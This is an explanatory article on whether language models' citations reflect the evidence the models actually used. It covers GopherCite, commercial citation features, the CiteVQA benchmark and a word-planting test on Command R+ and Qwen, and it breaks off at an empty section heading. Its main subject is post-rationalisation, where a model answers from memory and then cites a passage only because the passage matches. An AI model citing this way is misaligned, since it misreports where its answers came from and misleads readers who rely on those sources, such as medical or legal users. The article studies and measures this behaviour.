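# Self-generated citations and quotes in language models: whether they show the evidence the model used

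## What a language model's citation claims

A self-generated citation is a source marker or quotation that a language model chooses and writes into its own answer. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, name Bing Chat and perplexity.ai as early commercial systems that answer questions in prose with references to web pages. A reference lets the reader check the sentence it follows. Many readers will also assume it shows where the sentence came from, but it may not, because a language model can answer many questions without consulting a source.

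### Retrieval and memory

A trained language model stores a good deal of factual knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, called this parametric memory. Because it is hard to update or inspect, they combined it with an index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million 100-word passages, and named the combination retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

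Their system has a retriever and a generator. The retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with the question's. The generator, a 400-million-parameter model called BART, receives the question and a passage joined into one text and writes an answer. In one version the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a sum over the top retrieved passages $z$:

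$$p(y\mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z\mid x)\; p(y\mid x, z)$$

Here $p(z\mid x)$ is the retriever's weight for the passage, and $p(y\mid x,z)$ is the generator's probability of the answer when that passage is in its context (the text a model receives as input).

A model of this form also gives the probability that each passage was responsible for the output. Lewis and colleagues tracked these probabilities word by word as a second version of the system wrote a quiz clue mentioning *The Sun Also Rises*. At the word "Sun", the probability was concentrated on a passage that names the novel. After the first word of the title, it spread out over the passages. They suspected that parametric memory was enough to finish the title, and BART did complete it from "The Sun" without any passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia, the system also answered 11.8%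 of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that can only copy words from passages would score zero on those questions. So a RAG answer could come from the passages, parametric memory or both, and both could contribute to a single book title.

In systems that cite, the developer usually pastes a handful of numbered passages into the context of a general-purpose language model and instructs it to put a passage number after each statement. The model generates the "[1]" the same way it generates the words before it, and no part of the system computes a weight for each passage.

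### Three ways of making a citation

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sorts citing systems by what the model has in its context and when the citations are added. In some systems, the model answers from memory, and the system then searches for passages that match the answer. In others, the model answers with retrieved passages in its context, and a separate search adds the citations afterwards. In a third kind, the model writes the citation markers together with the answer.

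Wallat and colleagues call citations added after the answer is written unfaithful by design, whether or not the model had passages to work from. The component that picks the source has no access to the process that produced the sentence, so it can only choose a source by its similarity to the sentence. Citation markers written with the answer may reflect that process, but they aren't guaranteed to. Like written-out reasoning steps, these markers are explanations that a model generates of its own output, and van Dort and Heuss (2026) point out in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that earlier work had already found such explanations inconsistent with the computation that produced the output.

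The method also affects how often the cited passage supports the statement. Gao and colleagues measured this on ALCE, their benchmark for answers with citations, which draws 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They gave ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) five passages and told it to cite them. They also had it answer without any passages, then attached to each statement the best match among the top 100 retrieved passages. In the table, citation recall is the percentage of statements fully supported by their cited passages.

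| Dataset | Correctness, passages in context | Correctness, from memory | Citation recall, passages in context | Citation recall, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | 40.4 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 26.7 |
| QAMPARI (questions with a list as answer) | 20.8 | 32.9 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| ELI5 (how and why questions) | 12.0 | 18.6 | 51.1 | 15.5 |

The datasets use different measures of correctness, so the table's figures can be compared only within a row. On two of the three datasets, the model did better when it answered from memory. Gao and colleagues read the outputs and found that irrelevant passages easily distracted the model. Its answers from memory were often right but worded unlike any passage, which made them hard to match to passages afterward.

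Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found the opposite ranking with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On ALCE's questions, their most elaborate method of citing afterwards included 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for the most elaborate method of citing during generation. This is probably because their method retrieves, attaches and verifies in several rounds, whereas Gao and colleagues matched once. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards as the default for high-stakes work in fields such as medicine and law. But they measured whether citations matched the reference citations and whether human annotators thought the evidence supported each claim, not where the statement came from. Citing afterwards can identify a statement's source only by resemblance.

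### Support and origin

A reader who sees "[1]" after a sentence assumes that passage 1 backs the sentence (support) and that the sentence came from passage 1 (origin). Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe the marker as "a promise about provenance", meaning origin. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system that answers a question about drug interactions from its training data and then cites a document that happens to confirm the answer, so the document supports the answer but is not its origin.

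Wallat and colleagues use a smaller example. A model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given two documents. The first states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and the second states that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites both.

If the model took the answer from Document 1, its citation of Document 1 is faithful, or right for the right reason. If the model instead produced the answer from parametric memory and cited Document 1 because the text agreed with it, the citation is still correct, since Document 1 contains the statement, but it is not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The citation of Document 2 is also post-rationalised, but it is wrong, because the model answered from memory and cited the document only for containing the word "Berlin". A careful reader will catch that error, but no reader can detect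 the post-rationalised citation of Document 1, because the model would have written the same output if it had used the document.

Wallat and colleagues hypothesised that models post-rationalise, meaning that a model answers from memory and picks a source by some shallow process such as word matching. To look for this, they and later Khan and Bhuyan copied a few words of an answer into another passage and checked whether the citation changed.

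Their definition of a faithful citation has three parts. Let $A$ be the set of documents in the context and $s$ a statement in the answer. A citation of document $a$ for $s$ is faithful if

- $a$ is in $A$,
- $a$ supports $s$, and
- $a$ had a causal effect on $s$.

Support is thus necessary for a faithful citation but does not suffice. Wallat and colleagues concede that the definition is abstract, and they derive two conditions that a faithful citation has to meet and that an experimenter can test:

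1. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either give a different statement or arrive at the old one by another route, from a different document or from memory.
2. If someone adds irrelevant documents to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

In the Berlin example, an experimenter could rewrite Document 1 so that it names Bonn. A model that relied on the document might then answer "Bonn", but it might also keep answering "Berlin" from memory, which condition 1 allows. If it still cites the rewritten document for "Berlin", the new citation is unfaithful, since the document no longer supports the answer. This makes the original citation doubtful but doesn't prove it unfaithful. Passing either test proves little, because the conditions are only necessary. Condition 2 also assumes, as Wallat and colleagues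 acknowledge, that adding an irrelevant document doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

The causal part of the definition is hardest to apply when the model's memory and the passage agree. A model that has the fact in memory will still answer "Berlin" after Document 1 is deleted, so a deletion test would find that the document had no effect, even if the model had copied the answer from it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes how memory masks a document's influence in tests on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The masking appeared broadly across existing methods of context attribution, which measure from outside the model how much each part of the context influenced an output. For a fact as familiar as the capital of Germany, a deletion test may be unable to show where the answer came from.

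When a cited passage supports a statement, it is debatable whether it also matters that the model drew the statement from that passage. *Citation Failure* (2025) defines the goal of citations as supplying evidence for a statement, and treats influence on the output as a related but distinct subject. That seems right for readers who open every source and are competent to judge it, because they check the statement themselves. Wallat and colleagues and van Dort and Heuss are concerned with people who use legal or medical systems and face dense documents that they cannot easily assess. These readers depend on the model having worked from the document. The origin of a statement also matters when the statement is wrong. *ContextCite* (2024), which introduced a method of context attribution, gives the example of a model that misinterprets a fact in its context and writes an inaccurate statement.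 A search for supporting text may find nothing, but a measure of influence would lead to the misread fact, which a person could then use to correct the statement.

### Related terms

Researchers use several sets of terms for this distinction, and the terms don't quite match. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) noted that two research communities were using the word "attribution" for different things. People working on citation meant finding a source that supports an output, which Worledge and colleagues called corroborative attribution. They define it with a function that returns 1 if the source corroborates the statement and 0 otherwise. A source can corroborate a statement by containing the same words, a valid paraphrase, or text from which the statement logically follows. If another model produced the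 same output, the same sources would corroborate it.

People working on training data used "attribution" to mean finding the documents that caused a model to produce an output, which became contributive attribution. Worledge and colleagues' definition counts only training documents as sources and compares the model with one trained without the document in question. In their running example, a model is asked for the moon's diameter and answers "3,475 kilometers". If a model trained without a document would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed to the content of the answer. If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because the content is the same.

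Later papers apply the word "contributive" to the context instead of the training data. *ContextCite* uses it for the parts of the context that cause a model to generate a statement, and *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) does the same. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to whether an answer relies on the context or on prior knowledge. Testing the influence of a passage requires running the same model again, while testing the influence of a training document requires, in principle, training another model. An answer recalled from memory has contributive sources in the training data, in Worledge and colleagues' sense, but may have none in the later sense.

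The word "faithful" comes from research on explaining model predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for that judge. They also argue that human ratings measure plausibility, because people cannot rate faithfulness by inspection. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

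In this scheme, if a cited passage supports a sentence but the model didn't get the sentence from it, the citation is a plausible but unfaithful explanation of where the sentence came from. The fit is imperfect because support is worth more than plausibility. Whether a passage implies the sentence doesn't depend on how convincing a reader finds it, and a passage that does imply the sentence gives the reader evidence that it is true.

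Jacovi and Goldberg warn that any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. One such counter-example shows only that a method is not perfectly faithful, so they call for assessing how faithful it is for a given model, task or range of inputs. By that standard, a single post-rationalised citation is uninformative, and it is more useful to measure how often a particular model produces them on a particular kind of question.

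### How entailment models score support

Checking support by hand is slow, so most evaluations use an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another. ALCE uses one called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters. The function $\phi(p, s)$ equals 1 if the classifier predicts that passage $p$ implies statement $s$, and 0 otherwise.

To measure citation recall, Gao and colleagues join all the passages cited for a statement into one text. The statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the joined text implies it, and 0 if not. They score citation precision for each citation, to detect irrelevant ones. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not imply the statement and the other cited passages still imply it without that passage. A citation scores 1 if the statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Gao and colleagues do not penalize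 redundant citations as long as each passage implies the statement by itself, because human writers also cite redundantly.

For the Berlin answer, which cites Documents 1 and 2, recall is 1 because the two documents together imply that Berlin is the capital. The citation of Document 1 has a precision of 1 because that document implies the claim on its own. The citation of Document 2 is irrelevant and scores 0, because Document 2 does not imply the claim on its own and Document 1 is sufficient without it. Average precision is 0.5.

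The method measures support reasonably well. Gao and colleagues had people judge the same outputs. For ChatGPT's answers on ASQA, citation recall was 74.7 according to the human raters and 75.3 according to the classifier. Agreement on individual judgements was weaker, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. The disagreement on precision arises partly because the classifier has no category for partial support, which human raters recognise.

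The Berlin scores are the same whether the model took its answer from Document 1 or from memory, because the classifier receives only a passage and a statement. Van Dort and Heuss distinguish between whether a source could support a claim and whether it caused the claim. In one of ALCE's tests, ChatGPT answered the ASQA questions without any passages, so every statement came from parametric memory. Citation recall was still 26.7, meaning that passages the model had never received were scored as fully supporting about a quarter of its statements.

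Some evaluations go further and infer a sentence's origin from whether the retrieved passages support it. *CiteEval* (2025) instructs annotators to label a sentence as coming from retrieval if the retrieved passages support it fully or partly. They label it as coming from the model's own knowledge only if its content cannot be found in, or reasonably inferred from, the query, the passages or the rest of the answer. Under these rules, a fact the model recalls from memory counts as retrieved if it also appears in a retrieved passage. These are the facts on which post-rationalisation can occur without a visible error.

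Evidence of where an answer came from has to involve the model. Van Dort and Heuss hold that it requires looking at the model's internal computation, since identical text can come from a document or from memory. That is true of any single answer, but an experimenter who can change the documents and run the model again has more evidence. Wallat and colleagues' two conditions are predictions about what should happen in those further runs.

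## GopherCite: a model that picks its own supporting quotes

In March 2022 the AI laboratory DeepMind presented GopherCite, a language model that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). They wanted people to be able to judge a claim from the quotation alone. They built the system on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Newer systems have overtaken GopherCite, but its design shows which features of a citation a program can guarantee and which depend on the model.

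### How GopherCite writes an answer

GopherCite sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and keeps up to ten of the resulting pages. Many pages are too long for the model's context, so the system cuts each one down to the text around Google's snippet. The model then writes many candidate answers, up to 64 in the main experiments. For each candidate, the system gives the model the question and text from a single page, cycling through the pages.

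A candidate is one string in a fixed format: first the answer, then the title of the page, then the quote, with short runs of punctuation to mark where each part starts and ends. For a question about the cartoon series Scooby-Doo, the model wrote "A Great Dane dog." and the title "Scooby-Doo", followed by a sentence from the Wikipedia article that mentions a talking Great Dane of that name. A language model generates text from left to right, so the probability of the string splits into two factors:

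$$P(\text{answer}, \text{quote}\mid q, c) = P(\text{answer}\mid q, c)\; P(\text{quote}\mid \text{answer}, q, c)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $c$ is the retrieved text. Both factors depend on $c$, but the model chooses the quote only after it finishes the answer.

An unconstrained model can misquote its source because it writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary and sampling according to the scores. After the first stage of training, Gopher copied its quotes perfectly about 75% of the time. Menick and colleagues prevented the remaining errors with constrained decoding, in which a small program tracks which part of the format the model is writing and limits the tokens it can use. In the answer, the program allows any token. In the title, it allows only tokens that spell out the title of a page in the context. In the quote, it blocks every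 token that would not match a run of words in the retrieved text.

The rule lets a quote break off and resume elsewhere in the text. The hand-written examples that Menick and colleagues gave Gopher do this, and mark the cut with dots: "The balance sheet [...] best demonstrates the basic accounting equation." That quote is fair to its source, but the rule would also permit a cut that removes the word "not". Constrained decoding guarantees only that each fragment is in the source, so the model can join fragments into a sentence that the source doesn't contain.

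### Training on human preferences

Constrained decoding does not help the model choose a relevant quote, so Menick and colleagues relied on human judgement for that. They found no suitable dataset of answers with quotes, so they prompted Gopher with a few examples to generate tens of thousands of candidates and paid contractors to pick out the good ones. They then fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 of those.

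The contractors saw a question and two candidates, each an answer with its quote. They marked a candidate as plausible if the answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and as supported if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also said which candidate they preferred. Menick and colleagues used 33,242 such comparisons to train a reward model, a separate 7-billion-parameter model that predicts which candidate a person would prefer.

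The reward model is used both to train Gopher and to select its answers. During reinforcement learning, Gopher writes candidates and the training procedure adjusts it towards those with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. When a user asks a question, the reward model scores all the candidates and the system displays the highest-scoring one, a step called reranking. If the highest score is below a chosen threshold, the system abstains and answers "I don't know".

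The table gives the percentage of questions for which human raters found the response both supported and plausible. Menick and colleagues used small samples, 115 questions from Natural Questions and 121 from ELI5, so most figures have a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 6 to 8 points.

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first candidate | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| With reinforcement learning, first candidate | 60.9 | 46.3 |
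| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Answers and evidence from the dataset's human annotators | 83.5 | none |

Reranking made the largest difference. Reinforcement learning helped when the system wrote only one candidate, but on Natural Questions it gave no further improvement when combined with reranking. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made the candidates too similar, so there was less to choose from. They had also weighted this stage of training towards ELI5.

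The scores rose further when the system could decline to answer. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, raters found more than 90% of its responses on Natural Questions supported and plausible, and more than 80% on ELI5. Human annotators scored lower on Natural Questions, at 83.5%, but they answered every question. In direct comparisons, raters preferred GopherCite's response to the annotators' 49.5% of the time, counting ties as half. On ELI5, they preferred it to top-rated Reddit answers that contained links 42.9% of the time.

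### Four assumptions about a quote

A person who reads an answer with a quotation beneath it may assume four things, and GopherCite checks only two of them.

| Assumption | What checks it in GopherCite |
|---|---|
| The quote exists in the source | Constrained decoding |
| The quote supports the answer | The reward model, trained on human ratings |
| The model used the quoted passage to reach the answer | Nothing |
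| The model left out no passage that contradicts the answer | Nothing |

The existence check guarantees that a quote appears in the source, but the support check only predicts whether a rater would say the quote supports the answer, and it is sometimes wrong. When asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral and quoted a Wikipedia sentence describing it as a Roman Catholic church in the town and a listed monument since 1906. The quote is genuine and about the right building, but it contains nothing about the building's fame, and the raters marked the answer as unsupported.

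Even a supported answer can be false. Menick and colleagues tested their system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of the responses supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative when they judged the answers alone against a list of correct ones. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues attribute some of these errors to the requirement that the model support its answer with a quote. If no web page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, the model has nothing to quote for the true answer.

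#### Whether the model used the passage

GopherCite's training does not favour an answer taken from the page over one taken from memory. The reward model receives the question, the answer and the quote, but not the rest of the page. If Gopher produces an answer from memory and quotes a sentence that agrees with it, the reward is the same as if the answer had come from that sentence. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their training rewards agreement between answer and evidence, and makes no attempt to ensure that the evidence is the reason for the answer.

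GopherCite writes its answer before the quote, so the generated quote cannot have shaped the answer. The source page could have, because it was already in the context. But Menick and colleagues list as an advantage of their format that a user can give the model a finished claim and have it continue with a quote. Used that way, the system produces post-rationalised citations by design. Methods that select the evidence before writing the answer avoid this problem.

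A high rating doesn't show that the model used a quote to reach its answer, because raters can also approve quotes found afterwards. The GopherCite paper tested Gopher, without fine-tuning, on ELI5 questions with search results in its context. In one version, Gopher wrote its own quotes under constrained decoding, and raters found 20.7% of the responses supported and plausible. In another, Gopher wrote only an answer, and a program then picked the sentences on the page that shared the most wording with it. That version scored 42.1%, even though the program had no information about how Gopher had reached its answer. The second version also selected among eight answers, so the quoting method may not explain the whole difference.

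#### Selective quotation

A quote can be genuine and support an answer that other evidence contradicts. Menick and colleagues name this as a limitation and give the example of a study that seems convincing to anyone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

Suppose a user asks whether a herbal extract called lorvane shortens colds, and the search returns two pages. Page A contains the sentence "In a trial of 60 adults, those who took lorvane recovered two days sooner." Page B contains the sentence "Three larger trials found no difference in recovery time between lorvane and a placebo." The system then displays this response:

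- **Answer:** Yes, it shortens a cold by about two days.
- **Quote, from page A:** "In a trial of 60 adults, those who took lorvane recovered two days sooner."

Constrained decoding allows the quote because every word of it is on page A. A rater would probably mark the answer as supported, because under the instructions raters must use only what is on the screen. In the version of the instructions that Menick and colleagues print, raters must also assume that Wikipedia is always correct. The reward model imitates the raters, so it would probably give the answer a high score too.

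The model could write "yes" without ignoring page B, because it writes each candidate from a context containing only one page, in this case page A. Other candidates, written from page B, would have answered "no" with an equally genuine quote. The reward model scores each candidate separately, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Besides judging support and plausibility, raters are instructed to prefer helpful answers, short evidence and natural English. None of these criteria depends on whether the other pages agree, so the user could receive "yes" because page A had a more concise sentence.

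Menick and colleagues suggest adding a second model that searches for evidence against the claim, an idea they take from research on debate between AI systems. Finding such evidence would be fairly easy in pages the search has already returned, because the system could compare the answer with all of them. Finding a contrary page that the search missed would require a new search, probably with a differently worded query.

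The GopherCite paper mentions other limits on what a quote can establish. GopherCite uses a single quote, while some claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument to connect them. GopherCite can also present one side of a contested question as settled. And some true statements have no short quote to support them. For example, supporting the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require checking every president's occupation.

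### What a commercial citation feature guarantees

Developers can now buy a guarantee that a model's quotes appear in the source documents. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offers this through the citations feature of its API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for the feature, describes how it works. The developer supplies documents and switches citations on. The API splits the text into sentences and passes them to the model with the question. As the model writes, it indicates in an internal format which sentences it is citing. For each citation, the API then returns a document number, a position and the text at that position, with the text in a field named `cited_text`.

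The documentation illustrates this with a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and a question about the two colours. In the answer, the words "the grass is green" come with the cited text "The grass is green." and its position in the document, characters 0 to 20.

GopherCite had to write out its quotes, with its sampling constrained to text from the source. With Claude's citation feature, the model only indicates which sentences to cite, and software copies them. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, connects the feature with a pattern that Matt Yeung had called deterministic quoting, in which software copies quotations from the source so that the model cannot alter them. Citing whole sentences also prevents a quote from being cut in a way that drops a "not", although a citation can still omit a qualification in the next sentence.

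In May 2026, Anthropic's *Citations* said that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A later version of the page omits that sentence and advises developers who extract data from documents to check that every field has a value and at least one citation, since the API guarantees neither. Anthropic also says in its sample code that the feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer did not provide. All of these statements are about whether the cited text exists, or whether there is a citation at all.

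Anthropic claims more for the feature than it guarantees. Its documentation says that citations return the exact passages that support each claim. Its announcement says that Claude cites its sources "for any claims derived from the source material", which is about where a claim came from rather than what supports it. Neither page describes a step that tests whether a passage supports the claim or whether the answer depended on it. Anthropic reported in May that in its evaluations the feature was significantly more likely than prompting alone to cite the most relevant quotes, but the documentation gives no figures.

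Claude's citations can omit material that influenced its answer. Developers can attach a title and background notes to each document, which the API passes to the model, but the model cannot cite them. If a note says that a contract has expired, Claude may use this in its answer, but no citation will point to the note.

### How often models cite the right evidence

A model can cite a passage that exists but is the wrong one. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often that happens when models answer questions about long PDF files. The benchmark has 1,897 questions on 711 documents, which average about 41 pages and include financial, legal and medical texts. The 20 models tested received the pages as images or as PDF files. Each model had to answer the question and, after each piece of evidence, give the page number and the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or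 figure it was citing.

Ma and colleagues tested which evidence was necessary by hiding the candidate passages and tables one at a time and having a strong model try the question again. If the model could no longer answer correctly, they labelled the hidden passage or table crucial. They also discarded questions that Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, could answer without any document, which reduces the chance that a model can answer the remaining questions from memory.

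Their main score, strict attributed accuracy (SAA), is 1 for a question or 0. It equals 1 if

$$\text{Ans} \geq 4 \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{Rel} \geq 4 \ \text{ or } \ \text{Rec} \geq 0.6)$$

Ans is the quality of the answer and Rel is how well the cited evidence supports it, both scored from 0 to 5. Another language model assigns these scores, and on 200 samples its averages were within 0.16 points of those from human experts. Rec is the share of crucial elements that the model boxed. A box counts if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the total area they cover together. Because either Rel or Rec is accepted, a model still gets credit for a citation that supports the answer but isn't among the crucial elements.

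The table shows results for some of the models, with answer quality rescaled to 100. Page recall is the share of pages with crucial evidence that the model cited.

| Model | Answer quality | SAA | Page recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 57.8 |
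| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 7.5 | 31.1 |

The first four models answer about equally well, yet their SAA ranges from 17.5 to 76.0, so answer quality is a poor guide to whether a model's citations are right. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers*, a news report on the benchmark, notes that GPT-5.4 drops from 87.1 to 59 when its citations must also be correct. The first number is an average grade and the second is a pass rate, so the 28-point difference is not the share of correct answers that fail to cite appropriate evidence. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), a follow-up that uses the benchmark's single-document questions, calculates that share directly.

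Ma and colleagues sorted the failures to check whether any came from the task of drawing boxes. Only 1% to 5% involved the right element with an imprecise box. Between 34.8% and 51.7%, depending on the model, were correct answers that cited the wrong page or element. A few of the wrong pages may be numbering slips, since the models had to count from the start of the file and ignore the printed page numbers, but these would still be a problem for the reader.

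Image quality explains only part of the gap between commercial and open models. The open models received shrunken pages because their contexts are smaller. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8, while answer quality fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. But Qwen3.6-Plus received pages at full resolution and still scored 17.5. Scores also varied with the type of document. The best score was 85.0 on academic and technical papers but 63.3 on newspapers, magazines and similar publications, which have more irregular layouts. The test included no Claude model and required coordinates on a page, so its results are weak evidence of how accurate Anthropic's sentence-based citations are.

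One of the published cases shows a different error from post-rationalisation. The question asked for the hourly rates of two roles in a contract with five optional extension years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly and wrote that they came from the table headed "Contract Optional Years", but it drew its citation box around a different price table, where the first-year rate was $145 instead of $170. A model is unlikely to know the rates in such a contract from training, so GPT-5.4 almost certainly read them in the right table and then cited the wrong one. A reader who checked only the box would have concluded that a correct answer was wrong.

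Ma and colleagues also found that answers tended to be better when the cited evidence was better, and they suggest that locating evidence may help a model answer. The correlation could have a simpler cause, since easy questions are easier both to answer and to find evidence for. A second test provides somewhat stronger evidence. When models were given only the pages that contained the evidence, answer quality rose from 79.3 to 84.6 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 67.0 to 71.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B. This shows that finding the right page helps, but because the models didn't choose the pages themselves, it doesn't show that they rely on the passages they cite.

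CiteVQA comes closer than an entailment score to measuring whether a model used the evidence it cited, because hiding an element tests whether the answer depends on it. But Ma and colleagues ran that test with one strong model while building the benchmark, to find which evidence each question requires. They did not hide the passage that each of the 20 models cited and ask that model again. A model may therefore correctly cite the evidence a question needs but have reached its answer from another passage.

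## Command R+ and Qwen: citations that move when a few words are copied

The planting test is meant to detect post-rationalised citations. It applies Wallat and colleagues' second condition for a faithful citation, which concerns irrelevant additions to the context. Wallat and colleagues described the test in a December 2024 preprint and published it with additions in July 2025, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025). Khan and Bhuyan repeated it on a smaller model in September 2026 and added a control.

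### How the planting test works

The experimenter has a model answer a question from a handful of retrieved passages, with citations. The experimenter then copies a few words of a cited statement to the end of a passage the model did not cite for that statement. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in the set, and the experimenter checks whether it now cites that passage for the statement.

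In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and gave it five passages. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, an extract from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarised the plot of "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman television series, and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from the model's answer to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in its context.

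Four stray words in another passage should not change the citation if the model cites the passage it took the fact from, but they easily could if it writes the answer first and then looks for a passage with similar wording. Khan and Bhuyan add that a reader who checks the new citation will find the answer's wording there and feel reassured. But a reader who looks at the rest of the passage will see a plot summary that ends with an incomplete sentence.

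### Command R+ on Natural Questions

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They chose a model that writes its own citations because they thought it more likely to be faithful than a system that adds citations afterwards. For each of 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, the model received five Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens each.

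Cohere's prompt has Command R+ predict which documents are relevant, predict which it will cite, write an answer without citations, and then write the answer again with citations. The model therefore adds citations only after completing a draft, although it had the documents in its context when it wrote that draft. In 522 of 1,430 cases, Command R+ cited only some of the documents it had predicted it would cite, which Wallat and colleagues took as a first reason to doubt its citations.

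Command R+ cites sources for short phrases, with a median length of four tokens, and cites an average of three documents per phrase. Wallat and colleagues copied such phrases into three kinds of document. The table shows how often the model cited the altered document for the phrase, counting only cases where the phrase appeared again in the new answer.

| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase appeared again | Altered document cited | Rate |
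|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but never cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited, but for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, Command R+ correctly answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two documents. Wallat and colleagues then added one of the random documents, about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with "Carl Weathers" at the end. The model kept its two original citations and wrongly cited the Nixon document as well.

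If Command R+ chose documents only by matching words, the three rates should be about equal, since the copied phrases were of the same kind. The much lower rate for random documents suggests that a document's subject also matters. The position of the random documents may also have contributed. Wallat and colleagues put them at the end of the list, whereas the other altered documents replaced their originals, and Command R+ cited the first document more than twice as often as the fifth. But the list ran from most to least relevant, so Command R+ could have cited the first document more often because it was more relevant.

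### What the 57% measures

The preprint's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". The published version repeats this claim in its abstract, but its new conclusion says that up to 57% "of such insertions" lead to post-rationalisation. Later papers have repeated the claim about citations, including *CUE-R* (2026) and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026). The latter applies it to "current attributed RAG systems", although the figure comes from one model and one dataset.

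The wording in the new conclusion is closer to what Wallat and colleagues measured. Command R+ cited a document they had altered in 57% of the 476 cases in which they planted a phrase. This figure excludes the citations in Command R+'s original answers, about five per answer. Finding what share of those were unfaithful would require testing whether each cited document influenced the answer.

The figure also depends on how we treat cases where the phrase did not appear again. Wallat and colleagues discarded them because a citation for a new statement cannot be compared with a citation for the old one. If those cases counted as failures to follow the planted words, the rates would be 9% for random documents, 39% for relevant ones and 35% for those cited for another statement.

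The published version also distinguishes a statement from the claim it expresses. In this example, the statement "Carl Weathers" expresses the claim that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. Under the revised definition, a faithful citation must support the claim. The altered Nixon document contains the statement but not the claim, so it does not support the answer.

The published version adds an experiment to test whether the model could have produced its answers from the altered documents alone, in which case some of the suspicious citations might be faithful. Wallat and colleagues reran Command R+ on the cases where it had cited an altered document, with only that document in its context. The model produced the original phrase again in 14% to 21% of cases, though they had expected almost none. It may have answered from memory or taken the planted words as a hint. Even if all 57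 such cases among the relevant documents were faithful citations, 216 of the 476 (45%) would still be suspicious.

Wallat and colleagues also ran a comparison, and its result is a bigger problem for the test. When the context held only the originally cited documents, Command R+ repeated the phrase in just 30% to 41% of cases. They suggest that some of the original citations may have been unfaithful, but also that language generation is unstable. If the model's wording changes this much when its context changes, some of its citations may change for the same reason.

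### A control without planted words

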